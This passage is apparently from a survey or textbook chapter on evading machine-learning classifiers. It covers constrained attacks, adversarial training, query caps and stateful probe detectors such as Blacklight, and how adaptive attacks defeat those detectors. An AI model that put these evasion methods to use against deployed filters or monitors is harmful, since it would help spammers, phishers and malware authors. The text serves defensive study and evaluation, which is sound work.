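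A filter without negative weights is less accurate because it ignores words that suggest an email is honest. If the five-word filter loses its three negative weights, any email with "free" scores at least 1.5, so the filter blocks the honest email about an invoice and a meeting. The designer can lower the constant from −0.5 to −2.5, so that an email with only "free" scores −0.5 and passes. The original spam, with both "free" and "winner", scores 1.0 and stays blocked whatever words the spammer adds. But the spammer can now evade the filter by deleting either word, while the old filter required at least two changes.

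A monotonic classifier is a good defence against attackers who can add content but not remove it. Someone padding network packets is roughly in this position, as is a malware author who fears breaking the program. Spammers can respell words freely, so this defence restrains them less.

### Features an attack has to keep

An attacker can't change some features without breaking the attack. Tong and colleagues (2019) call these *conserved features*. A designer who identifies them can train the classifier on the assumption that they will stay the same, so that it can rely on them more heavily. For example, attackers could not evade the five-word filter when they had to keep both "free" and "winner".

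Showing that a feature is conserved is difficult. An attacker can change a feature while keeping the message's meaning, as with the respelling "fr3e". To be useful, a feature must also separate the classes. Most advertising spam needs some way for the reader to respond, such as a link, but so many legitimate emails contain links that a link is weak evidence of spam.

A defender might look for conserved features by finding what all known attacks have in common. Sheatsley and colleagues did something similar in their simulation. They couldn't replay altered traffic to see whether it still did harm, so they kept every feature within the range seen in the data for each type of attack. In their example, traffic from denial-of-service attacks always had a packet rate of at least about 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the simulated attacker couldn't go lower.

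Restricting a feature to the range seen in past attacks is a cautious way to avoid claiming impossible evasions, but a defender shouldn't assume that future attacks will stay within that range. Past attackers may have sent packets quickly because nobody was blocking fast traffic. Once a classifier relies on packet rate, attackers have a reason to find out how slow an attack can be and still work. The defender has to test the limit on real attacks by changing the feature and checking whether the attack still does harm.

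### Training on feasible attacks

In *adversarial training*, the designer alters inputs to fool the classifier and trains it on them with their correct labels. The limits on what an attacker can change determine which altered inputs the classifier learns from.

Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, describe the training as a game. The defender picks the classifier's weights w, the attacker sees them and replaces the original inputs Xᵢ⁰ with altered ones Xᵢ, and the defender looks for the weights that do best after this response:

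min over w of max over X in S(w) of F(w, X).

F is the defender's total loss on ordinary and altered inputs. S(w) is the set of the attacker's best responses to w in which every altered input has a similarity of at least δ to its original. If several responses serve the attacker equally well, the defender assumes the attacker will choose the most harmful one.

The paper illustrates the need for the limit with a spam email that reads "Your account has been compromised! Click here to recover it". The filter represents each email by 128 numbers from BERT, a language model, and measures similarity by the angle between two such lists. A rewording that says the account is in danger has a similarity of 0.992 to the original, while a string of meaningless letters has a similarity of only 0.735. By the paper's loss formula, the filter's estimated probability of spam is 58 per cent for the rewording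 and 36 per cent for the string. (The paper describes the rewording as evading the filter, which would require a threshold above 58 per cent.) An attacker without limits would therefore choose the string, and the filter would train on emails that no spammer would send. Setting the minimum similarity, δ, to 0.9 rules out the string.

Benfield and colleagues report that their method does better on average than the existing approach, which does not limit the attacker. The limit is still rough, because their attacker changes the 128 numbers rather than the words, and the result may not match any email. Choosing δ is also difficult. They suggest measuring it from pairs of original and disguised inputs, but admit that a defender rarely has these, and otherwise recommend trying several values. A value chosen because it works best on past spam will reflect how far past spammers went.

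In their 2021 paper, Simonetto and colleagues tried two defences. The first trained the classifier on complete feasible attacks. The second added new features and rules. Each new feature records whether exactly one of a selected pair of changeable features is at or above its average, and a rule requires the new feature to stay consistent with the pair. The table shows how often the MoEvA2 attack succeeded.

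| Classifier | No defence | Training on feasible attacks | Extra features and rules | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loans, neural network | 97.5% | 85.2% | 80.4% | 77.4% |
| Botnets, neural network | 100% | 0.8% | 0% | Not tested |
| Loans, random forest | 41.5% | 3.9% | 19.7% | 0.8% |
| Botnets, random forest | 5.4% | 4.7% | 6.6% | 4.7% |
| Malware, random forest | 39.3% | 37.7% | 28.5% | 29.0% |
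| Phishing, random forest | 31.9% | 22.1% | 21.0% | 15.9% |

For the loan network, the combined defence used more attack examples than the training in the second column. With the same number of examples, training alone brought the success rate to 82.0 per cent, so the extra features accounted for less than five points of the combined defence's effect.

The strength of the attack used in training also mattered. When the researchers trained the loan network on examples from their weaker gradient attack, MoEvA2 still succeeded 94.9 per cent of the time.

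The extra features deserve some suspicion, even though the researchers found no loss in ordinary performance. In use, the system computes each extra feature from the other two, so any real application satisfies the new rule automatically, and applicants keep all the options they had before. The rule does hinder a search that changes the three numbers separately without making sure they agree. A stronger search would recompute the extra feature after every change, as CAPGD does with some linked features. Until someone tries this, it is unclear how much of the improvement would remain.

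### What the extra detection costs

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy tested adversarial training on all five network designs. For phishing, their headline results cover only malicious inputs. These results look excellent, especially for TabNet, but they leave out the legitimate addresses that the classifier blocks. The appendix to their paper *TabularBench* gives the precision and recall needed to calculate the share blocked.

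| Network | Phishing caught under attack, before and after | Legitimate addresses blocked, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TabTransformer | 8.9% → 56.7% | 5.7% → 7.9% |
| RLN | 10.8% → 56.2% | 5.5% → 8.6% |
| VIME | 49.5% → 69.8% | 7.1% → 8.5% |
| STG | 58.0% → 90.0% | 9.5% → 21.8% |
| TabNet | 11.0% → 91.8% | 4.5% → 59.4% |

TabNet has the best result in the middle column because it labels most addresses as phishing. TabTransformer gained 48 points, while the share of legitimate addresses it blocked rose by about two points, which some users might accept. A fair comparison would set every network's threshold to block the same share of legitimate addresses before the attack.

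Training can also fail in the opposite direction. On the botnet data, the trained TabNet caught 0.2 per cent of botnet connections even without an attack. Its overall accuracy was still 99.3 per cent, because only 0.7 per cent of the connections came from botnets.

### Does training on impossible inputs help?

Training on feasible attacks is much harder than training on unrestricted changes, because feasible attacks take longer to generate and someone must first write the rules that define them. Training on unrestricted changes could in principle be enough, since a classifier that resists every change within some distance also resists the feasible ones within that distance.

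The adversarial training in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* provides some evidence for this. Simonetto and colleagues trained with ordinary PGD, which had produced no valid loan applications or botnet records in their earlier work. They then tested with CAA, which follows the rules. On the loan data, TabTransformer's detection under attack rose from 7.9 to 70.3 per cent and RLN's from 0 to 63.0 per cent. Detection of ordinary inputs also improved slightly.

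The other three designs fared much worse on the same data. VIME improved only from 2.4 to 10.4 per cent. STG fell from 53.6 to 12.1 per cent, and without an attack it caught 15.6 per cent of the applications it should have rejected, down from 66.4. TabNet caught none. Benfield and colleagues predict this kind of damage when a classifier prepares for an attacker who can do too much, but the experiment doesn't establish that the missing rules caused it. Ruling out other problems with the training would require training the same networks once with the rules and once without.

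The argument from distance is also incomplete, because it covers only feasible changes within the distance used in training, and real changes can be larger. A malware author who copies in a block of code may alter hundreds of features without affecting what the program does. Training on small changes to every feature does not guarantee that the classifier will withstand a change that large.

*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) surveys constrained attacks and finds that they handle different types of constraint, so their outputs range from loosely to fully realistic. Someone who wants to save effort could start with rules that are easy to enforce, such as keeping certain features fixed and values within valid ranges, then use a sample of fully feasible attacks to check whether the remaining rules make a difference.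 The designer can train the classifier on any inputs that help, but the final test has to use feasible ones.

### Where the benchmarks stand

*TabularBench* is the broadest comparison so far, covering more than 200 neural networks and five data sets. It tested several ways of adding artificial records to the training data, and none was best throughout. The simplest method, which combines half the features of one record with half of those of another from the same class, was best in 7 of 20 combinations of data set and network. On the phishing data, some networks trained on artificial records without any attacks did better than others trained on attacks alone.

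In the same benchmark, the results depended heavily on the permitted distance. When the limit for the phishing data was raised to ten times its usual value, TabNet's detection fell to zero if it had received only adversarial training, but stayed above 40 per cent if the training also included artificial records.

All the malware classifiers in the benchmark resisted the attack, with or without special training, but Simonetto and colleagues go too far in calling them completely robust. The researchers themselves describe the data as hard to attack because it has 24,222 features. In the botnet results, one network fell from 94 per cent to zero under a longer search, which is a reason to wait for a longer search or a different attack before calling the malware classifiers completely robust. The result also doesn't extend to malware detectors in general, since attacks on the two Windows detectors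 succeeded.

Many published studies of attacks leave out some of the limits on what an attacker can change. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviewed 53 studies and found that 33 considered which features the attacker can change. Only 13 of those also covered both the valid form of each feature and the relations between features.

More recent work applies these attacks to *tabular foundation models*, which learn from many tables in advance and then classify new records using a few labelled examples. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) used CAPGD and CAA because they covered what the other available attacks could do. It left out CaFA, which learns its rules from the data, because the rule-learning step couldn't handle so many constraints. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* uses a simplified attack in the style of CAPGD and leaves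 a comparison with the full version to future work. It also uses two easy data sets, on which all three models tested make very few errors when not under attack.

*FraudBench* (2026) measures how conclusions about financial classifiers change with the test procedure. A designer using any of these benchmarks to choose a defence should check each result for the rules the attack followed, how far it was allowed to change an input, how long it searched and what share of legitimate inputs the defence blocked.

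## Restricting what probing reveals

Even with limits on what they can change, attackers still have many ways to evade a classifier, and probing helps them find those ways. A defender can make probing less useful by keeping details of the classifier secret, returning less information or returning it later, limiting the number of probes, or replacing the classifier before the attacker finishes studying it. All of these measures burden honest users in some way, and most do nothing against an attacker who doesn't probe.

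### Secrets and Kerckhoffs's principle

An attacker who knows the training data, the features and the learning algorithm can build their own copy of the classifier. Huang and colleagues consider how well a defender can hide each of these. They advise designers to assume that attackers know the algorithm, as attackers of SpamBayes do because its source code is public. Features are a little easier to hide, but many filters use the same ones, and an attacker may be able to approximate an unusual feature with a simpler one. Training data is the most realistic to keep secret, because organisations often protect their users' data anyway, although a spammer still knows the part they sent.

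Barreno and colleagues describe a tension between keeping training data secret and making it representative. A spam filter needs training data that resembles real mail, and anyone with an inbox, including an attacker, has some. A company could train only on unusual private mail, but the filter would then do worse on everyone else's. Secret features also make it harder for honest senders to find out why their invoices are repeatedly marked as spam.

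Huang and colleagues apply a principle from Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 article on military cryptography. In their version, a system's security should not rest on unrealistic expectations of secrecy, because the protection fails once the secret gets out. Modern ciphers therefore make the algorithm public and keep only a short key secret, which users can replace if it leaks. A classifier has nothing quite like a key. If its weights leak, the defender has to retrain it, and training on similar data gives similar weights. Probing can also gradually reveal the weights without any leak.

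A secret can be worth keeping even if a determined attacker could discover it. A spammer earns a limited amount from each campaign, so a filter that takes 10,000 probes to evade may not be worth attacking, while one that takes 100 is. Barreno and colleagues recommend limiting feedback for this reason. Huang and colleagues also warn that assuming the attacker knows everything can make an evaluation too pessimistic.

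Keeping a classifier's details private is compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle, which concerns what the defender relies on. A designer can choose the classifier that does best against a fully informed attacker, then keep its details private and treat the extra work for real attackers as a bonus. It is dangerous to choose a classifier that is safe only while nobody knows how it works.

### Returning less, and later

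A service can return a label without a score, but customers then can't use the score to set their own thresholds or to choose doubtful cases for human review. An attacker can still estimate the score by sending more probes. In an attack called NES, described in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019), the attacker sends 50 slightly altered copies of a picture and uses the share that get the desired label as the score. Hiding the score therefore multiplies the number of probes by 50 at the standard setting. But the researchers found that NES still worked reasonably often with two copies instead of 50, so the increase may be much smaller.

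In email, most of the feedback comes from outside the filter. Spammers learn from bounce messages that an email failed to arrive. They can also learn that somebody opened an email by including a picture stored on their own server, which the reader's mail program fetches when the email is opened. Barreno and colleagues list removing bounces and blocking remote pictures as common defences, but add that nobody can remove every channel. A spammer can still open an account with the same provider and check the inbox. Removing bounces also means that an honest sender who mistypes an address never learns of the mistake.

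Delaying answers slows down attackers who can't send their probes in parallel, but few people would accept a mail service that holds every message for a day. The defender can more easily delay a penalty. If a service waits before closing a suspicious account, the attacker can't tell which probe exposed it.

### Random and false answers

A randomised classifier computes a probability for each input and assigns the label at random with that probability. Barreno and colleagues point out that this makes information more work for an attacker to obtain, but doesn't in principle reduce how much is available. They think randomisation suits few systems, because it can cause errors on ordinary inputs.

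Suppose a filter randomly gives the wrong answer 20 per cent of the time, whatever the email. One legitimate email in five then goes to the spam folder, which makes the filter too unreliable for ordinary users. But a spammer can still send each test message 15 times and take the majority answer, which will be wrong only 0.4 per cent of the time.

Randomising only the doubtful cases makes more sense. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, tested this with an ensemble of 50 linear classifiers, each trained on a random half of the features. If 40 of the 50 vote to accept an input, the system accepts it with 80 per cent probability. Against an attacker who believed every answer, the randomisation lowered the success rate of the anchor points attack by 22.9 per cent on average across five data sets.

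The researchers then let the attacker send each probe five times and keep only the inputs that the system accepted every time. An input with 40 votes passes that test about a third of the time, and one with 25 votes only 3 per cent of the time. The attack's success rate was just 5.1 per cent lower than against the same kind of ensemble without randomness. The random answers had undone the benefit of hiding the score, because the attacker could estimate an input's share of the votes from how often it was accepted. A defender could fix the random choice for each input, so that exact repeats get the same answer, but the attacker could then send slightly different copies.

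Anagram, an intrusion detector that Barreno and colleagues describe, picks several random stretches of bytes from a packet and tests each one separately. Repeated probing doesn't cancel out this randomness. To evade Anagram reliably, an attacker has to make the whole packet look normal, as well as every stretch that Anagram might pick.

Barreno and colleagues also suggest sending false answers, which could mislead an attacker. A mail provider could deliver a suspected spammer's test messages to the spammer's own account while blocking the same messages everywhere else. The spammer would then launch a campaign that nobody receives. But if the provider suspects the wrong person, an honest customer gets spam or believes an important email has arrived when it hasn't. The defender therefore has to identify the attacker before sending false answers.

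### Limits on the number of probes

The simplest limit is a cap on queries per account. According to Chen and colleagues, Google's Cloud Vision service let each user send 1,800 queries a minute in 2019. At that rate, the 14,720 queries their version of the Boundary Attack needed on average would take about eight minutes. A cap this high hardly slows an attacker, though it may protect the service from overload.

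A query cap low enough to stop an attack would also stop large customers. An attacker can get around the cap by opening more accounts, so its effectiveness depends on how hard it is to open an account. A service can make this harder by requiring a phone number or a credit card, but that also puts off some honest users.

### Detecting a series of probes

A defender can instead try to limit only the people who seem to be probing. Attacks that search for a small change to one picture send many near-copies of it, while most customers send unrelated pictures. *Stateful detection* looks for this difference by keeping a record of earlier queries. Chen and colleagues built a detector that works as follows:

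1. Store each account's recent queries, for a fixed time or up to a fixed number.
2. Convert every picture into 256 numbers with an encoder, a neural network trained to give similar numbers to a picture and a rotated, shifted or brightened copy of it.
3. For each new query, find the 50 most similar stored queries from the same account and compute their average distance from it.
4. If the average is below a threshold, raise an alarm, clear the record and close the account, either at once or after a random number of further queries.

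They tested it on CIFAR-10 images. The attacker had to make the classifier give each image a particular wrong label without changing any pixel value by more than 5 per cent of its range. The attacker opened a new account after every alarm.

They also tested attackers who knew of the defence and used *query blinding*, which disguises each query so that it no longer resembles the earlier ones but still gets the same label. Attackers can do this by changing the brightness, for example, or by training an *auto-encoder*, here a neural network that redraws the picture differently each time. Another attacker trained a substitute model on widely spaced queries and only had to change the label to the next most likely one. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's figures.

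| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Average alarms | Share of possible alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NES | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 | 100% |
| Boundary Attack | 100% | 14,720 | 288 | 100% |
| NES with small brightness changes | 55% | 13,500 | 264 | 100% |
| NES with auto-encoder | 76% | 13,400 | 97 | 37% |
| Boundary Attack with auto-encoder | 61% | 34,200 | 240 | 36% |
| Substitute model | 14% | 8,192 | 82 | 51% |

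As *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) explains, a detector that compares each query with k others can raise at most one alarm for every k + 1 queries, or one in 51 here. In the first three rows, the detector raised nearly every alarm it could. A plain cap of 50 queries per account would have made those attackers use about as many accounts, but it would also have stopped honest customers who submit thousands of unrelated pictures.

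The number of accounts therefore depends largely on how many probes the attack needs, and later attacks need far fewer. RayS uses a median of 328 probes, and a detector with k = 50 could raise at most six alarms over that many. That median is for the easier task of causing any wrong label, but this is enough for many attackers.

The encoder helped most against heavily disguised queries. The auto-encoder version of NES set off 97 alarms when the detector used the encoder, but only 12 when Chen and colleagues compared pictures pixel by pixel. They kept the encoder secret, so Kerckhoffs's objection applies to the detector too. An attacker could study the encoder by sending batches of similar pictures and watching which accounts the service closes. The researchers estimate that each closed account would reveal about 5.6 bits (one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question) and that the attacker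 would need thousands of accounts. The service could reduce this to at most 4.4 bits per account by closing accounts only when their query count reaches a power of two, but attackers who ignore the encoder might then need only half as many accounts.

### What detection costs each side

Chen and colleagues also calculated how much time or money an attacker would need to avoid alarms with a single account, assuming the attacker knows which queries would set one off. If the service stores queries for 100 hours, the attacker has to wait that long to avoid each of the 97 alarms, a total of over a year. If it stores the last 10,000 queries, the attacker can push out the old ones by sending 10,000 random pictures each time. At Google's price of $1.50 per 1,000 queries, this costs about $1,500 in total, compared with $20 for an attack on an undefended service.

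An attacker with 20 accounts working in parallel could cut the year to about three weeks. Replacing closed accounts is cheaper than sending random pictures if a new account costs less than about $15.

Chen and colleagues estimate that storage costs the defender at most $0.14 a month for a user who sends queries at the maximum rate for 100 hours. Keeping people's queries also puts their privacy at risk, but the service can reduce that risk by storing the 256 numbers for each picture instead of the picture itself.

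False alarms are the bigger problem. The researchers set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1 per cent of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, or about 50, if somebody sent them all in random order. The first flag would close the account. They acknowledge that a real service may need a lower rate. They also did not test honest customers who send near-copies, such as a photographer uploading a burst of shots or a company checking the frames of a video. The problem is worse in email, where every newsletter and receipt has thousands of near-copies.

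The detector protects one chosen picture at a time, so an attacker who will accept any mistake can send unrelated pictures until one gets the wrong label. This takes about 13 tries on a classifier with 92 per cent accuracy. The detector also can't catch an attack built entirely on a substitute model. Chen and colleagues suggest combining it with adversarial training against such attacks, but in their test doing so raised the classifier's ordinary error rate from 7.8 to 14.6 per cent.

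### Attacks on the detectors

Chen and colleagues found ways to weaken their detector but none that defeated it completely. Blacklight, a 2022 detector, also looks for queries that resemble earlier ones. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (2023), Feng and colleagues found that attacks adapted to such detectors, including Blacklight, could get past them. The detectors' earlier success against standard attacks was therefore poor evidence of how they would do against an informed attacker.

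*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) traces the weakness to a trade-off. A detector that considers only similarity has to ignore all but very close copies to avoid false alarms, so OARS, the attack by Feng and colleagues, can avoid detection by spacing its probes further apart. The paper also demonstrates an attack on Blacklight's similarity measure that needs few resources, and proposes a randomised replacement for the measure.

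Its own detector also checks how the classifier's scores change over time, because they follow a different pattern during an attack than during ordinary use. With both checks, the detector can flag less similar queries without raising as many false alarms. The paper reports a false-positive rate of 0.06, compared with 0.42 for other detectors. Even the lower rate would be too high for closing accounts automatically. If that rate applied to each customer's series of queries, a service with 1,000 honest customers would close about 60 of their accounts.

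The new detector may be an improvement, but like Blacklight before the re-evaluation, it has not been tested by independent researchers trying to defeat it. An attacker who knows about the second check might disrupt the pattern by mixing the probes from several attacks. A defender should not yet assume that the detector will hold against attacks designed for it.

### Replacing the classifier

A defender can also change the classifier so that what the attacker has learned goes out of date. Huang and colleagues describe retraining as a possible defence for this reason. But retraining has to happen faster than the attack, and a weekly update is too slow to interrupt an attack that takes eight minutes. More often, the defender retrains after an attack, using the evasions as new examples of malicious inputs.

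Somebody has to find and label those examples, and the new classifier may block legitimate mail that the old one accepted. Retraining also gives attackers a chance to influence the training data. In earlier work on anomaly detectors, Huang and colleagues found that keeping all past data makes a detector much harder for attackers to shift, but slower to adapt when honest behaviour changes.

Whether retraining can help depends on what the successful attacks look like. Suppose a website checks visitors for natural mouse movement and typing. All known people show both, and all known bots show neither. If the site accepts visitors who show either sign, a bot can get in by faking one, and the site can respond by requiring the other. If the site requires both from the start, evasion is harder, but any bot that succeeds looks exactly like a person on both features. The site then has to find a new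 feature before retraining can help.

Sethi and colleagues use a similar example to argue that strict classifiers are a poor choice in the long run. On artificial data with ten features, a strict classifier accepted only 4 per cent of the anchor points attacks, while an ordinary one accepted 99 per cent. But in a separate test, 67 per cent of the attack inputs made against the strict classifier resembled legitimate data, compared with 10 per cent of those made against the ordinary one.

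This argument is weaker for real attacks, which have to do more than evade the classifier. Inputs generated by the Anchor Points attack need not do any harm, but a spam email that matches legitimate mail on every feature may no longer sell anything. Stopping 96 per cent of attacks is also a large benefit to give up for easier retraining later.

Sethi and colleagues propose deploying a classifier that uses half of the features and keeping the other half in reserve. Probing the deployed classifier reveals nothing about how the reserved half affects the label. After an attack, the defender can switch to a second classifier trained on the reserved half. The table shows how often each classifier accepted inputs made to evade the deployed one.

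| Data set | Training accuracy, all features | Training accuracy, half the features | Attacks accepted, deployed classifier | Attacks accepted, reserve classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial data | 100% | 100% | 99% | 67% |
| Mouse movements (CAPTCHA) | 100% | 100% | 99% | 65% |
| Phishing pages | 93.1% | 89.4% | 99% | 47% |
| Handwritten 0 and 8 | 97.1% | 95.1% | 99% | 32% |
| Handwritten 1 and 7 | 99.5% | 94.9% | 99% | 32% |

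The reserve classifier doesn't prevent the first attack, and it still accepts between a third and two thirds of the inputs. But it can help the defender notice an attack without labelled data, because the two classifiers will suddenly disagree about many inputs. The approach reduces training accuracy by up to 4.6 points. Its advantage is also temporary, since the attacker can start probing the reserve classifier as soon as it goes into use.

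Sethi and colleagues argue that keeping features in reserve doesn't violate Kerckhoffs's principle, because the attacker may know all the features and is only misled about which ones matter. This is only partly convincing, because an attacker who suspects that some features are in reserve can imitate legitimate inputs on every feature, for instance by hiding the offer inside a copy of a real business letter. The choice of which half to reserve is more like a key than most secrets about a classifier are, because the defender can change it, but only while enough useful features remain.

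### Testing against an informed attacker

A test of any of these defences should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. For a stateful detector, this includes how many stored queries it compares and how long it keeps them. The evaluator should run one test with the encoder and threshold secret and another in which the attacker has both. The difference between the results shows how much protection would be lost if they leaked.

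An evaluation should also assume a realistic number of accounts for the attacker. Chen and colleagues' detector compares queries only within an account, so an attacker with 20 accounts can send 50 probes from each, or 1,000, without any risk of an alarm. If the record expires after 100 hours, the attacker can send another 1,000. At that pace, the 14,720 queries of the Boundary Attack would take about two months, while RayS would need only seven accounts and no waiting. A detector that compares queries across all accounts would make this harder, but it would also be more likely to flag honest people who send the same popular picture.

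The simulated attacker should be able to learn from the defence's reactions. If a service refuses a suspicious query but leaves the account open, the attacker uses up only one probe per refusal and learns which queries are too similar. The attacker should also be able to repeat probes when the answers are random, and to mix in harmless queries when the defender keeps a limited record.

The detection rate alone is a poor measure of success, since the attacks in Chen and colleagues' first test set off hundreds or thousands of alarms and still succeeded every time. Reporting how many accounts and how much money and time the attacker uses before the first successful evasion is more useful. The evaluator should compare these figures with those for a plain cap on queries. The effect on honest users can be measured by how many of their accounts the defence would wrongly close in a month of real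 traffic, including those of customers who have good reasons to send near-copies.

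## Checking the simulated attacker against real ones

The simulated attackers described so far probe systematically, train substitute models or follow gradients towards a lower malicious score. Evidence about real attackers comes from samples of detected attacks, surveys of people who run classifiers, incident records, and tests in which developers invite outsiders to attack. Most of it suggests that real attackers use methods that take less effort than the simulated ones, but it rarely covers undetected attacks.

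### What evasive phishing pages do

A phishing page imitates a well-known company's website to steal passwords. Some security companies now use classifiers that check whether a page looks like a famous brand's, as Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues note in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (2023).

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for real attacks of the kind that researchers simulate. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and found no incident that involved gradients or similar methods. They then obtained data from a security company's phishing detector. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages, so human experts had to sort them. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small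 subset of the rest by hand, and later published screenshots of 100 evasive pages.

The pages used decades-old tricks. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes records of attacks on AI, lists 25 cases of a restyled company name, 23 of a blurry logo, 20 of cropping and 3 of masking. An attacker can use these tricks without knowing the classifier's weights or even probing it.

These changes also don't fit the usual limit on simulated attacks on images, which allows only tiny changes to each pixel. A new typeface for the company's name changes many pixels by a large amount. Attackers are instead limited by the need to keep the page believable to visitors. Yuan, Hao and colleagues, in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, tested this on 470 people and found that most evasive pages deceived them about as well as unaltered phishing pages. People noticed added typing errors more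 readily than a replaced background, although the background covers far more of the screen.

The sample contains only pages that made the detector uncertain, so it leaves out any page that the detector confidently accepted. An attacker who pushes the malicious score as low as possible, as in the simulations of Biggio and colleagues, would produce the kind of page that is missing. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that some attackers use gradients.

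Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, drew their pages from a different source, a set of 15.7 million addresses reported to an industry group between July 2021 and July 2023. Their program could still open 6.1 million of them. Removing error pages and limiting near-copies left 451,514 pages imitating 270 brands. They retrained seven published detectors on the same brands and tested them on these pages.

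The detectors performed 20.7 per cent worse than on the tidier collections in earlier papers. One of them, PhishZoo, detected 78 per cent of the phishing pages but also flagged 93 per cent of the legitimate ones. It named the right brand only 13 per cent of the time.

Ji and colleagues examined 6,000 failures by hand and found three kinds of evasion. Some pages exploited a weakness in the steps around the classifier, for instance by leaving out the login form that a detector looks for. Others had logos or layouts whose features resembled those of legitimate sites. A third group used simple changes, such as recolouring or removing the logo. Evasion explains only part of the drop in performance, because detectors with old reference lists also fail when companies redesign their logos and pages.

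The researchers also altered logos from 110 popular websites, using both visible changes and gradient-based ones. Both kinds seriously weakened logo-based detectors, and the gradient-based changes transferred between detectors. Attackers could therefore have used this more sophisticated method successfully, whether or not they did.

### One model inside a larger system

Most simulations attack a single classifier, but a real attacker has to get past the whole system. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a US non-profit's public database of attacks on AI systems, includes the phishing pages studied by Apruzzese and colleagues. The pages' altered logos got them past the model that compares a page's appearance with known brands, but other parts of the detector still flagged them. Counting only that model's errors would have overstated the attackers' success.

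Facebook's spam detector, another case in the same paper, has four layers, all of which mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers aim to stop large-scale attacks, including long series of probes. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. Because the system combines the results of several layers and delays its response, a spammer may not learn which action caused a penalty, or even that a classifier was involved. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom works for Facebook's owner, report that only a small portion of malicious activity gets through, and that getting through takes huge effort.

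Adding a model can also create a weakness. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) studied Gmail, where one model identifies the type of an attached file and sends it to a malware detector for that type. If the first model gets the type wrong, malware can go to the wrong detector. The researchers fooled the first model in 90 per cent of cases by changing 13 bytes of a file. Gmail has since adopted a hardened version, against which even a well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20 per cent of the time.

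The same paper considers attackers who don't compute gradients. They could make random changes, keep the most promising one and repeat. This attack has the same structure as the gradient-based one but wastes more effort on changes that don't help. Before dismissing a weakness found with gradients, an evaluator should check whether random search can find it too.

### The attacker's time

In the anti-phishing challenge of the 2021 MLSEC competition, teams tried to evade a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, both teams relied only on their knowledge of the field.

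A ranking by speed would have favoured the third-place team. Its 288 extra queries would have cost 43 cents at the $1.50 per 1,000 that Google charged for image recognition. If an expert's time is worth $50 an hour, 43 cents pays for about half a minute of work. Saving queries is worth much more effort if each one risks exposing the attacker, but an evaluation that counts only queries leaves out the expert's time, which may be the largest cost.

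Research has largely ignored how much money and human work an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Of these, 78 considered only deep learning, three gave a cost in money, and none counted human work.

Network intrusion detectors are even harder for an attacker to probe. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that these detectors aren't built to answer outsiders' queries, and considers simple blind changes the most practical attack. It also repeats the claim that nobody has concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients, citing earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues rather than a new search for such attacks.

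### What practitioners report

Researchers can also learn about real attacks by asking the people who run the systems. Siva Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, interviewed 28 organisations and found that most weren't equipped to protect their machine-learning systems or to detect and respond to attacks on them. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), another interview study, found evidence of semi-automated fraud against systems in use, and found that most participants lacked the understanding needed to secure their own systems.

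A later, larger survey of 139 practitioners, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse et al., 2022), concludes that security incidents involving machine learning are less common than ordinary ones, such as stolen resources or failures of access control. Neither an organisation's size nor how long it had used machine learning was measurably related to whether it reported such threats. Asked why they didn't defend their models, one respondent replied, "Why do so?"

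These answers can show what practitioners worry about, which attacks they have noticed and how they have responded, but not how often attacks succeed, because a successful evasion may go unnoticed. If most organisations lack the means to detect attacks, as the 2020 interviews suggest, a low number of reported incidents is weak evidence that attacks are rare. People may also keep quiet about incidents that embarrass their employer, and those interested in security may be more likely to take part.

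Self-report is more reliable for facts that practitioners can check. For example, they can know whether outsiders can download a model or see its scores, even if they have never noticed an attack. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) asked 271 practitioners how they use AI and compared their answers with the assumptions behind six widely studied kinds of attack. Every kind could apply to some real system, but researchers often assumed the attacker had information that outsiders seldom have.

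*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that people's background in security, machine learning and privacy influences how much they worry about these attacks. If so, two surveys can find different levels of concern about the same threat because they recruited different people.

### Two commercial products in MITRE's records

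Two ATLAS cases from 2019 come close to exploring a classifier and then exploiting what was learned. One involved Cylance's malware detector and the other Proofpoint's email filter. PromptRiskDB's *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection* and *ProofPoint Evasion* label them as exercises, though they are often described as incidents. Researchers at Skylight Cyber and Silent Break Security carried them out.

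| | Cylance | Proofpoint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feedback | Detailed logs exposed how the product scored files | The filter left its scores in email headers |
| Exploration phase | The researchers worked out which attributes raised or lowered a file's score | They sent many emails and trained a substitute model on the scores |
| Main constraint | The malware had to keep working | The email had to keep its malicious purpose |
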